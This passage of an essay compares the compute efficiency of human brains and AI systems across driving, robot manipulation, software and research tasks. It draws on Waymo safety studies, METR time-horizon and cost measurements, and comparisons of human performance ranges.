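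These are savings in compute, but progress in data efficiency is harder to measure. Patel doubts there has been much in recent years and thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. The benefit of methods that save data also depends on model size. Repeating text helps less as models grow, according to Qin and colleagues, while in Xu and colleagues' experiments the benefit of hiding tokens was about five times greater in models with around a billion parameters than in one with 72 million.

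## Driving and handling objects

Driving raises the same question about experience as language does, but the trained model also has to run on a computer that fits in the car and react in time. Handling objects adds another complication because robots' hands are very different from ours.

### Thirty hours and 271 million miles

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, or about 900 miles, assuming 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) reports that the company also runs its software through tens of billions of simulated miles.

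These totals overstate how much experience the software needed, because it drove most of those miles after it could already drive well. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study in which Waymo's cars already had substantially fewer claims than human drivers over their first 3.8 million miles. The human drivers in such studies also aren't beginners. If a typical driver has covered 12,000 miles a year for twenty years, the fair comparison is with 240,000 miles, not 900.

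| Driver | Miles | Multiple of the learner's |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, 30 hours | 900 | 1 |
| Experienced driver, 20 years | 240,000 | 270 |
| Waymo, first insurance study | 3.8 million | 4,200 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 300,000 |
| Waymo, simulated | over 10 billion | over 11 million |

If we count only driverless miles on real roads, Waymo's software had about 16 times as much practice as an experienced driver by the end of the first insurance study. This leaves out test driving with a person at the wheel. If 10 billion simulated miles also count as practice, the multiple is above 40,000.

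### Crashes per mile

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Its main result, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, was 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. Waymo's figures to June 2026 show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any injury.

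The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Crash rates are hard to compare mainly because companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Counting only the crashes that met this test, driverless Waymo cars had 64 over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

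The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, so the human drivers in their comparison probably had an easier task than Waymo's cars.

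Part of the machine's advantage comes from not driving drunk, tired or distracted, as people sometimes do, which has little to do with compute or algorithmic efficiency. Waymo found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people did, as one would expect from a driver that never looks away. Driver-assistance features in newer cars don't remove the difference. In a later insurance study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

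Waymo's cars also use equipment that people lack. Lidar measures distances with lasers, radar works through fog and heavy rain, and the car has a detailed map of each street. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the safety figures don't measure how safely the cars would drive in an unfamiliar town.

The figures also do not apply to driverless software in general. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver.

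### What the teenager already knows

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the LessWrong post discussed in connection with language, offers two main explanations for why the learner needs only thirty hours of lessons. One is that she has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what people are likely to do, so the lessons only adapt that knowledge to a new task.

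The other explanation is that the computer in a car is too small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it held nothing else. The brain has nearly 4,700 times as many if each synapse counts as one parameter. If driving follows something like the Chinchilla law, which nobody has established, a model that small needs much more data than a larger one to perform as well, and beyond a certain level of performance no amount of data makes up for its size.

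Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned simulators, so a lack of rehearsal is unlikely to explain why humans and AI systems perform differently at driving. Waymo (2026) built its latest simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. The simulator can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as meeting an elephant.

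Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of learning to drive with all of Waymo's training data. But he argues that no known general-purpose learning algorithm could learn to drive a real car in thirty hours with little instruction, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He doesn't accept that such an algorithm is already known but too large for a car or too expensive to run.

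In reply, the post's author guessed there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, almost 600 times what the learner gets, so even a success would not meet Byrnes's challenge. The author also conceded that learning to drive as people do would take a few algorithmic ideas that nobody has found yet, and expected those ideas to need more compute. The author and Byrnes therefore agree that something is missing but disagree about how different it is from current methods.

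### What fits in a moving car

On-board limits affect how engineers build these systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to make decisions in real time on a vehicle. It then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, and a student model drives the car.

Waymo also uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can suggest turning around even when the lane is clear. The model is too slow to steer, so a separate, faster network has to handle immediate control. If a model took 0.03 seconds to produce each token and wrote 100 tokens before deciding, a car at 30 miles an hour would travel 40 metres in those three seconds.

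Memory is again a tighter limit than arithmetic. An H100, a data-centre GPU that a car could carry, roughly matches Erdil's estimate of the brain's processing power but has only 80 GB of memory. A network the size of the brain, with 150 trillion parameters at four bits each, would need 75,000 GB. A conventional processor also has to fetch parameters from memory each time it uses them, whereas a synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place. If cars need so much data because their on-board models are too small, a count of FLOP/s would miss the shortage.

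This also suggests that the brain and the machine use much more similar amounts of compute for driving than for chess. Assuming a driverless car's computer performs 1e15 operations per second, it matches the middle estimate for a whole brain. The efficiency ratio would then be about 1, or anywhere from 0.01 to 100 across the full range of brain estimates. Counting only the part of the brain involved in driving would lower the ratio, but a car that only equalled the average driver might need less compute, which would raise it.

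### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test the two positions by training a general-purpose learner on about 18 years of video, virtual worlds and text, including what a passenger sees but no driving practice. They would then give it thirty hours of lessons in a driving simulator and compare it with new human drivers on unfamiliar roads. They would repeat this with networks of 32 billion to 100 trillion parameters, pausing the simulator while each network computes so that none fails for being slow.

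If only the largest networks learned to drive, size would be the main explanation. If a small network also learned, the earlier experience would have been enough. If they all failed, Byrnes would be right that no current algorithm can do it, although an inherited starting point could still explain part of people's advantage.

The cost depends on how many tokens a person's sensory experience is worth. On Patel's estimate of roughly 100 billion by adulthood, training a network with 100 trillion parameters would take

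6 × 1e14 × 1e11 = 6e25 FLOP,

less than twice what the largest Llama 3.1 model took. The LessWrong post's estimate of what a child sees by age twelve comes to 6e14 tokens at 4 bits each. Training would then take 3.6e29 FLOP, about 700 times as much as Grok 4, one of the largest language models of 2025. Byrnes's point that somebody would already have done it is therefore persuasive on the first estimate but not on the second.

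A simpler experiment would test only the effect of model size. Waymo could train its teacher and student designs on smaller and smaller shares of the same driving records, without letting the student copy the teacher. If the larger design drove as well as the smaller one after training on far fewer miles, the car's small computer would explain a good part of the gap.

### How much compute robots get

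Driving requires only a few controls, and the car should rarely touch other objects. A robot that folds laundry has to touch the clothes constantly and adjust its grip as they bend or slip. According to Epoch AI, models for this kind of work, called manipulation, still struggle to handle a wide range of tasks or show much dexterity in the real world.

Epoch estimated the training compute of 26 manipulation models that researchers had tested on real robots. In August 2025, the trend for the largest ones was about 1% of the trend for leading AI models in other fields. Several well-known robot models fell far below that:

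| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand that turns objects | OpenAI | 2018 | 2.2e20 |
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | 2023 | 5.7e23 |
| Helix | Figure AI | 2025 | 8.8e22 |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | 2025 | 6.1e22 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | 2025 | 5.8e23 |
| Grok 4, for comparison | xAI | 2025 | 5.0e26 |

Most of this compute went into language and image models that developers later adapted for robots. The largest training run on robot tasks, for GR00T-N1.5, took about 1e23 FLOP. The estimates exclude the compute used to generate practice data. For example, NVIDIA used a group of simulators to produce data for GR00T-N1. Training the largest simulator took about 3e24 FLOP, about 20 times as much as training GR00T-N1 itself. Including that compute would still bring the total to less than 1% of Grok 4's.

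A shortage of money or processors probably isn't the reason. Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train far larger language models, so Epoch infers that these companies can't yet put more compute to good use in robotics. Epoch suggests that scarce data and limited hardware may both be responsible. The evidence about data is mostly robotics experts' opinions, plus the fact that even the largest public robot datasets are tiny compared with what GPT-2, a 2019 language model, trained on.

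A comparison with children also suggests that compute isn't the main problem. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 1.6e23 FLOP in five years, which is between the figures for π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5. A five-year-old can handle a much wider range of objects than robots running these models can. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, but at the middle value the child gets far more skill from a similar amount of compute. The reason may be better algorithms, inherited abilities, or years of touching things with better hands.

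### Separating the body from its control

Robots' hands make it hard to judge the software. Many robots have simple two-fingered grippers and little sense of touch, so even a perfect program might drop a coin that a person would pick up easily. A large model may also fail because it reacts too slowly, even if it always chooses the right movement. A cup that slips from a gripper falls 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 44 centimetres in three tenths.

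Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, separates the two problems. Suppose a person folds 60 shirts an hour by hand and 15 an hour through the robot, while a program controlling the same robot folds 5. (These numbers are invented.) The total gap is

60/5 = (60/15) × (15/5) = 4 × 3.

The robot's body accounts for a factor of 4 and the program for a factor of 3. The first factor overstates the body's effect because it also includes the awkwardness of working through cameras and controls. The second doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of the operator's lifetime of experience.

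Even without such measurements, teleoperation provides some evidence, because developers also use it to record training examples. Every successful recording shows that the robot's body can do that task when a person controls it. If a program then fails at the same task on the same robot, the body can't be the reason, though it may still limit how fast a person or program could work. If no operator has managed a task through the robot, we can't tell whether the body or the software is the obstacle.

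Cars avoid this problem because people and programs control the same steering and brakes. This also makes data easier to collect. Waymo could learn from human drivers at first, and its driverless cars now supply far more miles of data than its human drivers do, while earning fares. Few robots are useful enough yet to gather experience on the job.

Erdil expects mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to keep their jobs longer than people who mainly do abstract reasoning, because manual jobs like these require so much dexterity. This advantage could shrink quickly if developers find a good source of robot data, because they could then increase the training compute for robot models about 100-fold before matching the largest language models of 2025.

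## Software and research work

People and AI systems can write software using the same files and commands, so poor robotic dexterity can't explain differences in their performance. Researchers can also give both the same time or money and measure how much each improves with a larger budget. These comparisons involve AI agents, which are language models that run commands, check the results and continue over many steps.

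### Task length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The formula for horizons that METR (2026) gives is equivalent to

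p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The first three rows below are estimates that METR (2026) published in January, before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March. The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October.

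| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
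| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's January figures, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

The latest values are much less certain than the early ones. Of the 228 tasks METR used in January, only 31 were long enough to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

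METR added much longer tasks in November, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

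A time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent worked or how much compute it used. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. A longer horizon could come from a more efficient model or from one that uses far more compute, and we need other data to tell which.

### Half the time or four times in five

A model that succeeds half the time needs someone to check everything it does. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.59, which gives the model an 81% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 33% chance at a 40-hour task. Its 50% horizon is 2.4 times as long as that of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is only 1.4 times as long.

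If an agent had a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each hour of human work in a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For the last three models in the table, it is between a fifth and a tenth. This suggests that some tasks are hard for a model for reasons other than their length, and that the failures aren't just random slips that build up over time.

METR's results for GPT-5 support this. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it has a 50% chance on each task with mixed results, and someone can recognise a correct answer. One attempt at every task gives a success rate of 50%. Three attempts give

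1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5³) = 62.5%,

and no number of attempts gives more than 67%. Repeating the work uses more compute but soon stops helping, because the tasks that the model always fails need something else. The real limit may be higher, since a model with a 20% chance of success would still fail six times in a row about a quarter of the time.

### Equal budgets for people and agents

RE-Bench, a 2024 test, has seven problems in machine learning research engineering. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe it as a comparison of agents and human experts under time limits. METR (2026) reports that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, both on RE-Bench and on PaperBench, a 2025 test. In chess, by contrast, engines gain more than people do from extra thinking time.

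The shape of an agent's curve suggests what limits it. If its results keep improving as the budget grows, it was short of compute, and a larger budget would narrow the gap. If they level off early, more of the same computation won't help, and the limit is probably the method, the training or the amount of earlier work the model can keep in context. But a flat curve doesn't prove that the model itself has reached its limit, because the harness also affects results. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved greatly when its harness preserved its reasoning.

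In July 2026, METR proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better value.

METR estimated the labor cost of progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR's interviews with two of the most active contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, although METR considers this figure very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that most of the time went into ideas that failed.

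The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and METR let them spend about $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have achieved about 4%. The AI agents seem to have run out of useful ideas before they ran out of money. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness could cut that cost substantially, but it doubts that this would increase the largest improvement an agent reached.

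METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent can reach only some of the apples, and it picks those with little effort. Running it again doesn't double the gain, because it looks for the same apples. A stronger model can reach higher, which would explain why Opus 4.8 found improvements that Opus 4.1 did not. People can reach more kinds of improvement, so their progress slows down less.

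Kirgis and colleagues list a large automated search on the same competition that, according to its developers, beat their human baseline. METR tested no model newer than Opus 4.8, so its figures may understate what current agents can do. It also measured agents working alone, although most researchers use them as assistants.

### What longer tasks cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses one of METR's charts to study how an agent's cost rises with the length of the task. He divides the agent's cost for a task by the time the task would take a person, which gives an hourly rate comparable with a wage.

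| Worker | Lower rate | Rate near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13, where its plateau starts |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. A person also costs $240 for a two-hour task. GPT-5 succeeds on two-hour tasks only about half the time, so each success costs around $480, even if checking the result is free.

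Ord uses "sweet spot" for the point where an agent's hourly rate is lowest. He puts the start of the plateau, somewhat arbitrarily, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Stronger models generally plateau at longer tasks, but they also tend to have higher hourly rates at that plateau. They don't always do better on small budgets. In another METR chart, o1 beat the newer o3 and GPT-5 when all three were limited to a few tokens.

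The human line on this chart has no plateau, largely because METR's vertical axis is the time people need for a task. A task that takes a person eight times as long is eight times as high on the chart by definition. The NanoGPT comparison is better evidence that people keep making progress, because it measures the speed of the finished program.

Ord had doubts about the prices for OpenAI's models in METR's chart, which seemed to be estimates based on o1. The true costs might be several times lower, which weakens his finding that some agents cost as much as people. His finding that the hourly rate rises with task length is stronger, because a wrong price per token would change GPT-5's rates on short and long tasks by the same factor.

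### Whether the costs will last

Ord concludes that METR's trend comes partly from rapidly rising spending on running models, and that practical uses will lag further behind it over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that he considered only models that were the best available at release. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year.

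On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

Both readings can be correct, because Ord looks at the longest tasks the newest models can do, while Epoch looks at the same task over time. If Epoch is right, the two-hour task that cost $240 with GPT-5 would cost $24 to $48 a year later, far less than paying a person to do it. By then the newest models would be able to do much longer tasks, which might again be expensive. Epoch's trend could also slow. Some of the savings come from small models trained to imitate larger ones, and these tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

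They also disagree about learning compute. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1 on a mathematics contest. In these, 100 times as much running compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the increase in training gained about half as much, he estimated that it would take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much training, to match the gain from running compute. Epoch replies that the charts have few data points and no compute figures. It also cites a smaller experiment in which a better training method more than doubled the gain from the same increase in training compute. The amount of learning compute needed to match an increase in running compute therefore depends on the algorithm, as does the trade-off between hardware and software in chess.

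### From tokens to operations

To compare an agent with a brain, we need to convert Ord's prices into compute. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5. Assume, as for Astra's games, that it has 100 billion active parameters and costs $10 per million tokens. The two-hour task then takes 24 million tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this is

2 × 1e11 × 2.4e7 = 4.8e18 FLOP.

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 7.2e18 FLOP in two hours. The same calculation for the 45-minute task gives:

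| | 45-minute task | 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with GPT-5 | $9.75 | $240 |
| Tokens | 975,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5's compute | 2e17 FLOP | 4.8e18 FLOP |
| Brain's compute | 2.7e18 FLOP | 7.2e18 FLOP |
| Efficiency ratio | 14 | 1.5 |

The ratios are as uncertain as the one for Astra's games. The cost also includes tokens the model read, which are usually cheaper than tokens it wrote, so the model may have processed several times more tokens than the table shows. GPT-5 doesn't fully match a person on the longer task either. If it needs two attempts per success, the ratio falls to about 0.75.

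The change between the columns is more reliable, because errors in these assumptions mostly cancel. GPT-5's efficiency relative to a person falls about ninefold as the task grows from 45 minutes to two hours. People are therefore at less of a disadvantage on longer tasks, and on tasks beyond the plateau, GPT-5 may not be able to match them with any affordable amount of compute.

Fewer tokens don't always mean less compute, because models can differ in how many operations they perform per token. From o4-mini to GPT-5.2, the number of tokens needed to score 27% on FrontierMath fell 8.6-fold. If GPT-5.2 performs three times as many operations per token, as the difference in price might suggest, compute fell only about threefold. That would still be a large gain in eight months, though developers may have achieved some of it with more learning compute.

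### Results on a company's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight.

If we fit METR's curve to these figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to just over two hours in October. It doubles roughly every five months, not much more slowly than METR's horizon, but remains far shorter than the working week reported for METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month has only two data points, neither for tasks that short, so this is weak evidence by itself. But the technology writer Ramez Naam also argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are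 Wrong* (2026) that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks has grown much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

Some of the difference comes from how METR times people. It times people who are new to each task, and they may need a day for something that an experienced employee does in two hours. The rest probably comes from the tasks themselves. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real work: a program can score them all, none involve other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

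Inside OpenAI, too, success depends on more than task length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless find agents worth a lot of compute. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of compute a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. At Ord's rate, a software engineer would cost $960 for eight hours. With the assumptions used for GPT-5, $2,400 buys about 4.8e19 FLOP, while a brain performs 2.9e19 in eight hours. An ordinary researcher there may thus direct more computation in a workday than their own brain performs. These figures leave out the work of checking the agents' output. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*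 notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

### Research without an answer key

Most of these tests have a score that an agent can try to improve, but Kirgis and colleagues tested research that has no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each, with $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

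The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a fault in the harness and extend the deadline. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, nearly all of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers were poor, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

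One of these agents spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%. With the same assumptions about price and size, that is around 2e19 FLOP. A researcher who worked on the question for 500 hours would use 1.8e21 FLOP, about 90 times as much. But more money wouldn't have helped the agents, because they failed to find a use for the rest of their budgets.

The agents also had useful criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again with a better design. The reviews listed serious flaws beside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

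GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a different harness, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the failures weren't specific to one model or its software. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, though, and the quoted criticisms are too basic for bias to explain easily.

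If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use their judgments as rewards in training, and agents might learn how to use a larger budget. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers. METR's November results give some reason for doubt. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

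## Comparing human performance across domains

Comparing people's performance on different tasks removes most of the uncertainty about the brain's total compute, because the same brain does all of them.

Total hardware also varies little from person to person. In a sample of 46 men cited in Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a factor of 1.4. Other factors vary much more between tasks, such as how much of the brain takes part, how well its methods suit the task and how much the person has practised.

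Suppose a person works on a task for T seconds. Let H be her brain's total compute per second and s the share of it that goes to the task. Let e be the efficiency of that share relative to the best known program, so that if e is 0.01, the program needs only a hundredth as many operations. The matching compute M is then

M = H × s × e × T.

Dividing by T gives the compute a machine needs to match each second of human effort. When we compare two tasks, H cancels:

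(M₁/T₁) / (M₂/T₂) = (s₁ × e₁) / (s₂ × e₂).

If compute explains why people do well at some tasks and badly at others, most of the difference should come from s. Machines would need the most compute to match people on tasks that use the most of the brain, and would catch up on those tasks last as hardware got cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency explains it, e should vary widely and be highest where evolution or practice has improved the brain's methods.

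The earlier estimates rule out s as the whole explanation. A program needs about 20 operations to match one second of the record-holder's mental multiplication. Stockfish 8 needs 1.4 million to 67 million to match one second of a chess champion's thought, and EfficientNet-B2 needs 10 billion to match one second of a person naming pictures. The product s × e is therefore roughly 500 million times larger for naming pictures than for multiplication. If only s differed and naming pictures used 1% of the brain's neurons, multiplication would use about two neurons.

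### Old skills and valuable skills

Moravec attributed differences in efficiency to the age of each skill, since evolution has had longer to improve seeing and moving than reasoning. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. Selection is slow even when the benefit is large. Antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common in laboratory bacteria, and writing is only about 200 human generations old.

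Erdil gives communication as an example of an old skill that evolution improved little. Animals have signalled to one another for a very long time, but an animal that communicates well gains little if the others communicate badly. Computers exchange data much faster than people do. A typical American home can download data at 262 million bits per second, according to the New York Times (2024). A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, according to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey of human abilities by Zheng and Meister (2024).

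This example is weaker than it looks because part of the gap comes from the channel rather than from either side's algorithms. Computers communicate through cables, while people use sound. People also need to send fewer bits. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can convey a lot because the speakers share a language, a history and a situation.

Erdil's argument also assumes that evolution had room to improve on its early designs. If it found the best design early, further time would have made no difference. He takes AI's poor performance on some old skills as evidence that better designs existed, though he admits that this isn't decisive. The inference is also partly circular, because the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance.

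The order in which machines caught up with people fits the theory only loosely. As it predicts, machines matched people early at multiplication and chess but still haven't at handling objects. But vision is far older than language, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that a program beat the human error rate on ImageNet in February 2015, almost five years before one reached human level at summarising text. Naming photographs is a small part of vision, and models still do worse than adults on simple visual puzzles. Even so, ImageNet's million labelled photographs seem to have mattered more than the age of the skill.

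### The gap between ordinary and exceptional people

Erdil proposes a way to recognise skills that evolution has optimised only weakly, without knowing their evolutionary history. Selection tends to remove differences in traits that matter greatly for survival. He argues that genes don't make anyone's metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. If the best people far outperform the median person after equal training, evolution has probably done little to improve the skill, and AI should automate it early. Erdil treats this performance gap as one signal among many.

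His idea also explains why Moravec's paradox is surprising. We tend to call a task easy if nearly everyone does it about equally well, so walking seems easier than chess.

Some evidence suggests that people differ widely in recent skills. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by Shockley in which a laboratory's top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of entrants scored nothing and one person scored 100. By comparison, the fastest runners are only about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

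These ratios depend on what one measures. Research output depends on many steps whose effects multiply, so someone 1.6 times better at each of five steps produces about ten times as much. Typing is a recent skill too, but its range looks narrow. The New York Times described a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the average speed was 51 words a minute and a small fraction reached 120 or more.

A fairer scale would measure the gap between two people by the extra compute a program needs to cover it. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and an average player's at 1500. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 played at 1903 with 4,300 positions per move and needed about 80,000 to reach Kasparov's rating. If each further halving of positions lowers the rating by 268 points, as it did at the bottom of his range,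 the engine would play like an average player at about 1,500 positions and like a beginner at about 250.

An engine needs about 50 times as much compute to match a champion as to match an average player, and 300 times as much as to match a beginner. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because they extend Hippke's results to speeds he didn't test. The players' brains are about the same size, so nearly all of the gap must come from how much of the brain each player uses and how well they use it.

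### Broken rocket cars

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, gives a reason to doubt that we can learn much about AI from variation among humans. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. The slow ones have broken fuel tanks, but they already incorporate nearly all the design work of a fast car. A car built from scratch could match the slowest one without most of that design work, so matching it would be little reason to expect the home-made car to match the fastest soon.

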